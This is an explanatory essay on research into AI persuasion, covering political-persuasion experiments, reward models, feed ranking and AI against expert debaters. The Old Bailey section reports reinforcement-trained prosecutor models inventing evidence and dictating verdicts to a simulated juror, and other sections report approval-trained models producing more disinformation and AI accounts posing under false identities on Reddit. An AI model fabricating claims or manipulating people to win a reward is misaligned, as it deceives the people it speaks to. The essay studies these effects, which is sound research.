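The click reward that OpenAI added to ChatGPT was based on what users liked. A campaign or an advertiser may care more about changing people's minds, and can adjust a language model for that in much the same way, by scoring replies on how far they shift the audience's beliefs and favouring those that score highest. This score doesn't measure truth, so accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which kinds of reply persuade people.

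*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test of this on real people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

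The average effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than the message did. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other was to use a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's belief would change. At each turn, the chat model generated 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method did not change the chat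 model, so any gain came from selecting among its replies.

Some arithmetic shows what such selection can achieve. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The real gain is smaller, because the reward model predicts imperfectly:

gain per turn = 1.63 × (correlation between predicted and real effect) × (spread of real effects)

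For illustration, if the correlation is 0.4 and the spread is 0.5 points, selecting from 12 candidates gains 0.33 points per turn. Selecting from 20 raises the gain only to 0.37. Halving the spread halves the gain, so selection helps little when a model's candidates are similar.

For two openly available Llama models, selection added 2.3 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3, while imitation made no clear difference. The smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. For commercial models, selection added only 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave less variation for the reward model to act on.

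Other changes that people often worry about mattered less. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their training after the initial stage.

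### Why the number of claims matters

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions for the model. The plainest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, draw out the participant's views before arguing (a method called deep canvassing), or present lots of high-quality facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. This counts against theories like Katz's, in which an argument has to address the need that an attitude serves, though a language model may just be bad at deep canvassing.

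To see why facts worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call its information density. Instructions that produced more claims also made conversations more persuasive, by 0.30 points per extra claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

That association is strong, but the experiment randomly assigned instructions, not the number of claims, and the instructions may also have changed the tone and length of the replies. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, with a margin of error from 0.09 to 0.99. The number of claims also explains only part of the reward model's success. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 points each would be worth about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. Something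 else about the replies must have contributed, perhaps which claims they made.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate all 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated well with the model's, at 0.84. But every message in the sample came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so it is less certain how accurate the ratings are for messages from other models.

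Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the reply (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | no clear change | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The reward-model result is the clearest evidence that optimising for persuasion lowers accuracy, because the researchers assigned the reward model at random and changed nothing else. Accuracy did fall, but only slightly. The GPT-4o comparison shows a much larger drop but is weaker evidence. OpenAI retrained the model for its own reasons and has not published what it changed, so the retraining could have raised persuasiveness and lowered accuracy without one causing the other.

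Instructing models to present high-quality facts also made their claims much less accurate, and here the instructions were assigned at random. With that instruction, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The March 2025 GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Taking 25 and 10 as round figures, a participant heard roughly 16 true claims and 9 false ones instead of 8 true and 2 false. That is twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

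Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of using every method at once. They used a statistical model to predict which conditions would be most persuasive and examined the 500 conversations it ranked highest. These moved people 15.9 points, and moved those who initially disagreed about 26 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the average conversation. (The preprint reported 22.1 claims and 29.7% for the top 500.) That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. At 0.30 points per claim, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points of persuasion.

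### Whether the false claims did the persuading

A persuader might need false claims because they are more striking than true ones. Or the false claims might be a by-product of having to make many claims quickly, because a model that has to produce 25 facts about rail fares in nine minutes will run out of ones it knows well and start guessing. If so, a careful persuader could replace the false claims with true ones without becoming less persuasive.

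In an experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, while its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which is within the range of chance.

The result fits the by-product account but is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the model barely followed the instruction. In a conversation with ten claims, a change of 2.5 percentage points is a quarter of one claim. Even if a false claim persuaded twice as well as a true one, the instruction would have added less than a tenth of a point to persuasion, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of about a point either way.

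Two other results are more convincing. In each experiment, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Imitation training also made the Llama models nearly 5 points more accurate without making them noticeably less persuasive. It seems that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. If so, persuaders have no particular reason to lie, but no reason to spend effort checking their claims either.

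Two things are missing from these accuracy figures. The raters judged claims one at a time, so they would not have caught paltering. The participants rated policies, not individual claims, so the data do not reveal which claims they believed, and nobody can work out a truth-tracking gap from them. What the experiments establish is that persuasive methods increased the supply of false claims. (The models were also the leading ones of May 2025. Among models that had the same later training, larger ones were more accurate, so newer models may well make fewer of these errors.)

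### Rewarding a prosecutor for convincing a juror

Unlike picking the best of 12 replies, reinforcement learning changes the model over many rounds, so the model can learn tactics it would rarely have used before. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on two small Qwen models playing the prosecutor in criminal trials.

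The cases came from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 for training and kept 100 for testing. Each came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence much easier to identify than in an open political discussion. The prosecutor made three speeches to a juror, played by a larger language model, and after each one the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was

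reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only checks that the reply has the right layout. A prosecutor who takes the juror from 0.10 to 0.60 earns 0.50 plus the small layout bonus, and earns exactly the same whether the evidence is real or invented. The prosecutor's instructions did say to be honest, but nothing in the reward depended on it.

A neutral juror began 50% sure of guilt, while a stubborn one began 10% sure and was instructed to demand overwhelming proof. After 100 training steps against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Since the juror started at 10%, it ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average, whatever the case.

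The number of invented evidence claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial with the stubborn juror contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73% of trials for a smaller model trained against the neutral juror. Part of the difference may be that there was less to gain with the neutral juror, whose belief could rise by at most 0.5.

In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model told the juror about a handwritten note found in a back room and surveillance video from the public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial records predate surveillance video. The model also said that the evidence now pushed the probability of guilt above 90%, a tactic that Wei and colleagues call belief coercion because it dictates the juror's conclusion.

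The juror accepted the fabrications partly because it had been instructed that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever he revealed was always true. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an audience trusts the speaker and cannot check his claims. Wei and colleagues later had the same language model count the fabrications with the evidence list available, so the juror had lacked the list rather than the ability to use it.

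The models also invented more than before in tasks they had not trained on, where they played a seller persuading someone to view a house or a nutritionist giving advice. The larger model's inventions more than doubled in number.

A human check only partly supports the automated counts of misconduct. Reviewers agreed with 95% of the automated verdicts in 30 trials, but those trials came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct, not from the models that had learned to fabricate the most.

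### Honest methods also earned the reward

A rise in fabrication could mean that no other technique persuades the juror. To test this, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 attempts at the test cases and recorded which of 42 persuasion techniques each one used. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some combinations of model and instructions are more persuasive overall, so they subtracted both kinds of average difference before correlating each technique with the juror's final belief.

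Distorting real evidence, dictating the verdict and inventing facts were among the techniques most strongly associated with success. But several techniques on the legitimate list also did well, including logical argument. A model could have earned a higher reward by arguing better. The reward simply made no distinction, so training was free to reinforce whichever successful technique the model came across first. (The legitimate list is a generous one. It includes time pressure and playing on people's confirmation bias, and anchoring, another of its successful techniques, is hardly a model of candour.)

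I think the link between invention and success is compatible with the British data, or at least that the difference is easy to explain, even though false claims had no extra effect in that data.

 

Wei and colleagues did not hold the total number of claims fixed, and every invented claim adds to that total. A chatbot discussing rail fares can draw on everything written about them, but a prosecutor with a list of fifteen items has only those to use. If extra claims persuade whether or not they are true, a prosecutor who has used all fifteen can add more only by inventing them.

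### Lying and failing to notice

A model that invents a note may be deceiving the juror, or it may have lost track of what was on the list. To tell which, Wei and colleagues took 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Sometimes they asked directly, showing only the case and the evidence. Sometimes they replayed the trial to just before the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the question, which the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the record. They count a fabrication as deception if the model can recognise it as false, and as hallucination if the model accepts it as true.

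Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which fits the surveillance video. But models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications, and all of them did worse when the question came in the middle of the trial.

Wei and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fabricate because they fail to recognise fabrications. That is plausible, but their test used only false claims, so a model that had merely drifted toward answering "true" to everything would have seemed to lose the ability to tell true from false. Measuring that ability requires true claims as well, just as measuring truth-tracking requires both acceptance rates. Answers given mid-trial are also hard to interpret, because a prosecutor bent on conviction might lie to the judge too. In any case, failure to recognise fabrications cannot be the whole problem, since models that later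 learned to spot them almost perfectly kept producing them.

### Competing for buyers, voters and users

Sellers and candidates usually compete with rivals for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition with two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's favourite. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou didn't measure whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs, so the study is strictly a test of optimising for approval.

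The best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is in percentage points above an even split, as the trained Qwen model's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. The 188.6% is a relative increase, from about 17 of 1,024 posts (1.66%) to about 49 (4.79%). Nearly tripling the number of false posts is a bad result, but more than 95% of posts still passed the disinformation check.

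The absolute rates for text feedback, as judged by GPT-4o, were as follows:

| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
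| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter even as its posts became more popular. The two models started far apart on this measure and ended close together, so the audience's taste may have pulled both toward a similar style, which was less accurate than Qwen's old one and more accurate than Llama's. (Populist rhetoric is a different matter from accuracy, since a statement can be populist and true.)

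Many of the errors were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed 80 people, where the article said at least 78.

Two of the three comparisons in the abstract also combine results from different training runs, and the version listed for the ICML 2026 conference repeats them. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The simpler method raised sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9% and misrepresentation by 14.0%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Llama's own increases in that run were 26.2% and 8.5%.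 The mismatches make the trade-off between accuracy and success look more exact than it was, though they do not consistently exaggerate the harm. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, while its pitches became no more popular.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education and income instead of life stories. The gains in popularity were about as large or larger. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively in relative terms. Election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four training runs. Whether training for popularity also produced disinformation therefore depended on who was in the simulated audience.

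### Human and simulated audiences

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from the Llama model before and after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that simulated buyers can stand in for real ones in tests of which pitch people prefer.

The misrepresentations the grader found can explain only a small part of the trained model's improvement. If 2.6% of its 925 pitches misrepresented something, that is about 24 pitches. Even if people had chosen all 24, that would have added only about 12 wins to the 462 or so expected by chance, and the trained model won 520. Vaguer exaggerations that the grader did not flag may also have helped. Like the British data, this suggests that inaccuracy accompanied success more than it caused it.

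The experiments support different conclusions about cause. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned real people to different models and instructions, so they can conclude that an instruction to use facts changed more minds and lowered accuracy. Two other studies, by Wei and colleagues and by El and Zou, compared models before and after training on the same kind of task, so they can attribute changes in what the models wrote to the training. Their results don't show how many people would have believed it. Only Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing whether falsehood itself persuades, and their direct test was too weak to settle the question. A stronger test would compare two versions of a chatbot that make the same number of claims, with a fact-checker replacing the false claims in one version before anyone sees them.

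Simulated audiences are probably easier to fool than real ones in some ways. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and can punish a fabrication when they notice it, which would make fabrication less effective than it is in a simulation.

They also point out that simulated buyers may come to resemble real ones. If people let AI assistants do their shopping, sellers will write their pitches for a language model, and a model trained on simulated buyers will have trained on something very close to its actual customers. Whether a seller gains by inventing a silicone watch case would then depend largely on whether the assistant can look up the product's specification, much as the simulated juror could have caught the prosecutor if given a copy of the evidence list.

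## How ranking and limited attention decide which messages spread

The juror in the simulated Old Bailey trials had to hear all three of the prosecutor's speeches, but nobody has to listen to a campaign or a stranger on the internet. People hear only a tiny share of what others say in public. Much of that share now reaches them through social media feeds, where a program chooses the order of posts and users see only the first few. A false message can take a true one's place in a feed without persuading anybody.

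### How a feed orders posts

Large platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking, which puts first the posts that a user seems most likely to react to. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, had published much of its ranking code that March, so its method is unusually well documented. When a user opened the app, the program gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts she followed. For each post, a neural network estimated the chances of ten kinds of reaction, such as a like, a reply or a stay of at least two minutes. The program multiplied each chance by a fixed weight and added up the results:

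score = sum of (weight of each reaction × its predicted chance)

It then sorted the posts by score and made some adjustments, for example to avoid showing too many posts in a row by one author.

The next table uses weights that Twitter published in April 2023, but the posts and predicted chances are invented. A water company posts the result of a safety test, and an angry resident accuses the company of a cover-up.

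| Reaction | Weight | Test result | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Mute, block or "show less" | −74 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Score | | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The formula ranks the accusation above the test result, although the user is less than half as likely to like it, because a reply counts for more than a like. If the two counted equally, the test result would rank first. Despite its size, the penalty for muting or blocking would reverse the order only if the chance of such a reaction rose above about 0.4%. The formula doesn't account for whether a post is true, and a reply calling the post a lie counts as much as one thanking the author.

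Replies had a high weight partly because they are rare. According to Twitter's notes on the code, the company first set the weights so that each kind of reaction would add about the same amount to the average score. It later adjusted them to improve the platform's performance on the company's own metrics. X has since changed its ranking, so these weights only illustrate the method.

### What engagement ranking favoured on Twitter

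*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

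The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They reported more of every emotion they were asked about, although the researchers had expected the ranking to leave them happier and less angry, reasoning that a pleasant feed would bring them back.

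Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking raised engagement while lowering approval of political tweets.

When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. The drawback was that almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. With so few tweets to choose from, the new feed had little chance of including polite opponents. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and each took part a few times at most. *The Prosocial Ranking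 Challenge* (2026) has since tested five other ranking rules on real feeds.

A newer study of 715 American users of X also found that the feed favours content that makes people angry (24matins, *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère*, 2026). The researchers suggest that users reply to posts they dislike, and the ranking then shows them more (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). The high weight on replies would produce this result. The effect was stronger for Democrats. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar imbalance with automated accounts. Left-leaning accounts saw 80% more toxic content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant increase.

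People's opinion of ranked feeds varies with how much they use social media. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred ranked ones, but among the heaviest users 44% preferred ranking and 38% did not. Either heavy users get something from ranking that others don't, or people who dislike ranked feeds spend less time on them.

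### Outrage and false news

A feed that promotes angry posts favours falsehood only if false posts provoke more anger than true ones. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), Killian McLoughlin and colleagues studied more than a million links shared on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets. Links from low-quality news sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. Links that provoked more outrage were shared more, whichever kind of source they came from, and people were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first. The researchers suggest that some people share such stories to show where they stand morally, and may not much care whether they are true. For the social media data, however, they judged the quality of the source rather than checking each story, so some of the stories they counted as misinformation may have been true.

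In the most famous study of false news, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, each starting with a story that fact-checking organisations had judged. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so people were responsible for the difference. Ranking cannot explain the difference for most of those years, because false stories were already doing well when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016.

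Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false stories passed through longer chains of people than true ones. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data and found that nearly all the differences in the shape of the spread disappeared when they compared false and true stories that had reached the same number of people. False stories had longer chains because they had more retweets, not because falsehood travels in some special way, as the original finding had suggested to many readers. A simple model in which people are a little more likely to pass on each false story fits the pattern.

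Small differences of this kind grow quickly. If each share leads to R further shares on average, and R is below 1, the average chain contains

1 / (1 − R)

posts. Suppose R is 0.5 for true stories, which gives an average chain of 2 posts. If people are 70% more likely to share false ones, R is 0.85 and the average chain has 6.7 posts. A difference of 70% in sharing has become a more than threefold difference in size.

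The 2018 study cannot show how false news compares with ordinary true news, because fact-checkers choose claims that are doubtful and already popular, not routine news such as football scores or official statistics. The study therefore compares disputed stories that turned out false with disputed stories that turned out true. To address this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check about 13,000 other chains that the fact-checkers had not covered. The results were nearly identical, but these chains were also rumours. Exposure is also very uneven. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 American election.

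Ranking does not always lower the quality of the news users see. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that X's ranked timeline showed users less news than the chronological one, but from slightly more reliable and less extreme sources. However, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites audits in which X's ranking gave extra reach to low-credibility content. The effect probably depends on the year, the mix of users, and how else the platform adjusts a post's score.

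### Switching ranking off and on

In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics on the largest experiments of this kind. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months around the presidential election, giving some a chronological feed and the rest the usual ranked one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, from 2.6%. Their political attitudes, hostility to the other party and political knowledge did not detectably change. Two related experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other reducing content from like-minded sources, also found no detectable change in attitudes.

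Critics have disputed what the experiment shows. Michael Wagner, the project's invited independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta controlled the data and knew things about its systems that outsiders did not know to ask about. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later reported that emergency changes Meta made to its ranking in early November 2020 reduced the share of views going to untrustworthy news by at least 24%. These changes were in effect for about the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days.

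This is a serious problem for the finding that ranking protected users from untrustworthy sources, because the emergency changes had altered the usual feed at the time. It matters less for the finding on attitudes. The changes would have widened the gap between the two groups' exposure to untrustworthy sources, which should have made any effect on attitudes easier to detect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation for Meta's result. If ranking changes whom people follow, its influence will remain after it is turned off. An experiment that only turns ranking off would then find no effect, even if ranking had a large one. They tested this in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, by paying users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter of the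 4,965 people who finished had used the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could also test the effect of turning ranking on.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican policy priorities chosen | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
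| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the results in the first column are statistically significant, but none in the second column are. The second group was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain its null results. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. People who followed conservative activists because of the ranking kept following them afterward.

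Neither party loyalty nor hostility to the other party changed. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that such identities take longer to move than opinions on current issues. The people who had ranking turned on were unusual in that they had previously chosen to avoid it, and they were perhaps more open to influence because the ranked feed was new to them. The survey covered opinions, so it can't show whether ranking made anyone worse at telling true claims from false ones.

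None of these experiments can measure another possible effect of ranking, which is that it changes what people post. Users moved to a chronological feed still read posts by people who are writing for a ranked one. If ranking has led those people to write angrier posts, both groups in the experiment see them, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this, and Milli and colleagues name it as a limitation of their own study and of Meta's.

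Some evidence suggests that people learn what to post from the approval they receive. William Brady and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and retweets than usual for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. To measure how ranking affects what everyone posts, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities that seldom read each other, or for a whole country, and few companies have shown any wish to do that.

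### AI against expert persuaders

A ranked feed mostly carries messages that people write for large audiences. A chatbot can argue with each person individually, and is now more persuasive at this than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, held between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model.

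The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
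| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They wrote longer messages and made more factual claims afterward, but their gain of 1.0 point could have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average.

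An elite debater took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of under two points. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, which fits the link between information density and persuasion in the British experiments of 2025.

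That also limits what the result means for human campaigners. The experiment prevented people from pasting text, to stop them from cheating with a chatbot, but a real campaign worker can paste prepared answers full of facts. Canvassers had to type, although their experience is in talking to strangers in person.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated conversation, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may have little to do with real donations. The bonus was also a windfall, and the model had instructions to use an approach that had worked in an earlier study.

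Most of the persuasion had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is still impressive for a single chat after so long. For donations, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

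### Why influence outside experiments has been hard to find

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the effects of AI persuasion after the American midterm elections and found very little, even though AI may now be a better persuader than any that campaigns could hire. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly, losing key races by about four points more than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on the subject rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. None scored above 2, and some had used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

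The figure for replies is the most informative of these. Suppose that everybody who replied moved by the full 12.9 points found in the experiments. The average effect on the voters whom the campaign contacted would be

0.017 × 12.9 = 0.22 points

and after ten months, at the rate of decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found, about 0.03 points. Even that is generous, since most of the people who replied soon stopped. A chatbot can be extremely persuasive in conversation and still have almost no effect on an election if so few people want to talk to it.

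The same arithmetic makes the election results poor evidence about persuasiveness. Nobody could detect an effect of 0.22 points in polls that were off by four points. Most of the money also went to advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections, and Republicans would presumably have lost some of those races however they spent it. OpenAI can report only the influence operations it catches, and clumsy ones are easier to catch.

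Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to give the chatbot their attention, read long paragraphs that they would skip elsewhere, and may not hold their opinions very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. If the arguments cost almost nothing, most of the chatbot cost must go to getting voters' attention, an expense that better arguments do little to reduce.

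A more persuasive message may matter less than one that more people see. A campaign that reaches ten times as many people with half the effect on each person has five times the total influence. Once one side uses chatbots, its rivals can too. If both sides have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, opinion may end up roughly where it started, but voters would have received two sets of claims of doubtful accuracy instead of one.

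In one case outside the laboratory, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. By Linch's account, the AI did better than about 98% of the forum's users. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. The case fits the argument about attention quite well, since everyone who posts an opinion on this forum has asked for counterarguments.

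Linch concludes that today's AI systems are somewhere between an ordinary person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly understood. This seems a reasonable guess if persuasion includes getting people to listen, but the experiments support a much higher ranking for winning an argument by text with someone who is already listening.

### Persuasion in everyday conversations

People who ask a chatbot for help have already given it their attention, so it hardly faces the attention problem that defeats campaigns. At the rate above, a campaign that texted a million voters would get 17,000 replies. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and ChatGPT would have as many political conversations in a week if one user in 70,000 asked it about politics. Usually nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade anyone, but its answers may still do so.

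In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in language models' answers. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, into questions. Another language model then played users who responded in 15 different ways, from venting to arguing. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, and in some of them instructed the model to be persuasive. Without that instruction, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques, compared with 63% of 372 comments that people had written under the same Reddit posts.

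These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the techniques counted include encouragement and logical appeal, which was the most common and appeared in 69% of the models' replies. By this standard, a chatbot that gives a reason for recommending a bank account is using a persuasive technique, but its advice would be worse without the reason. Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and could not have done so with simulated users. Their more useful finding is that people on Reddit relied more on personal stories and negative emotions, while the models relied on logic, evidence and how they framed the question. This may be why users see the models as impartial.

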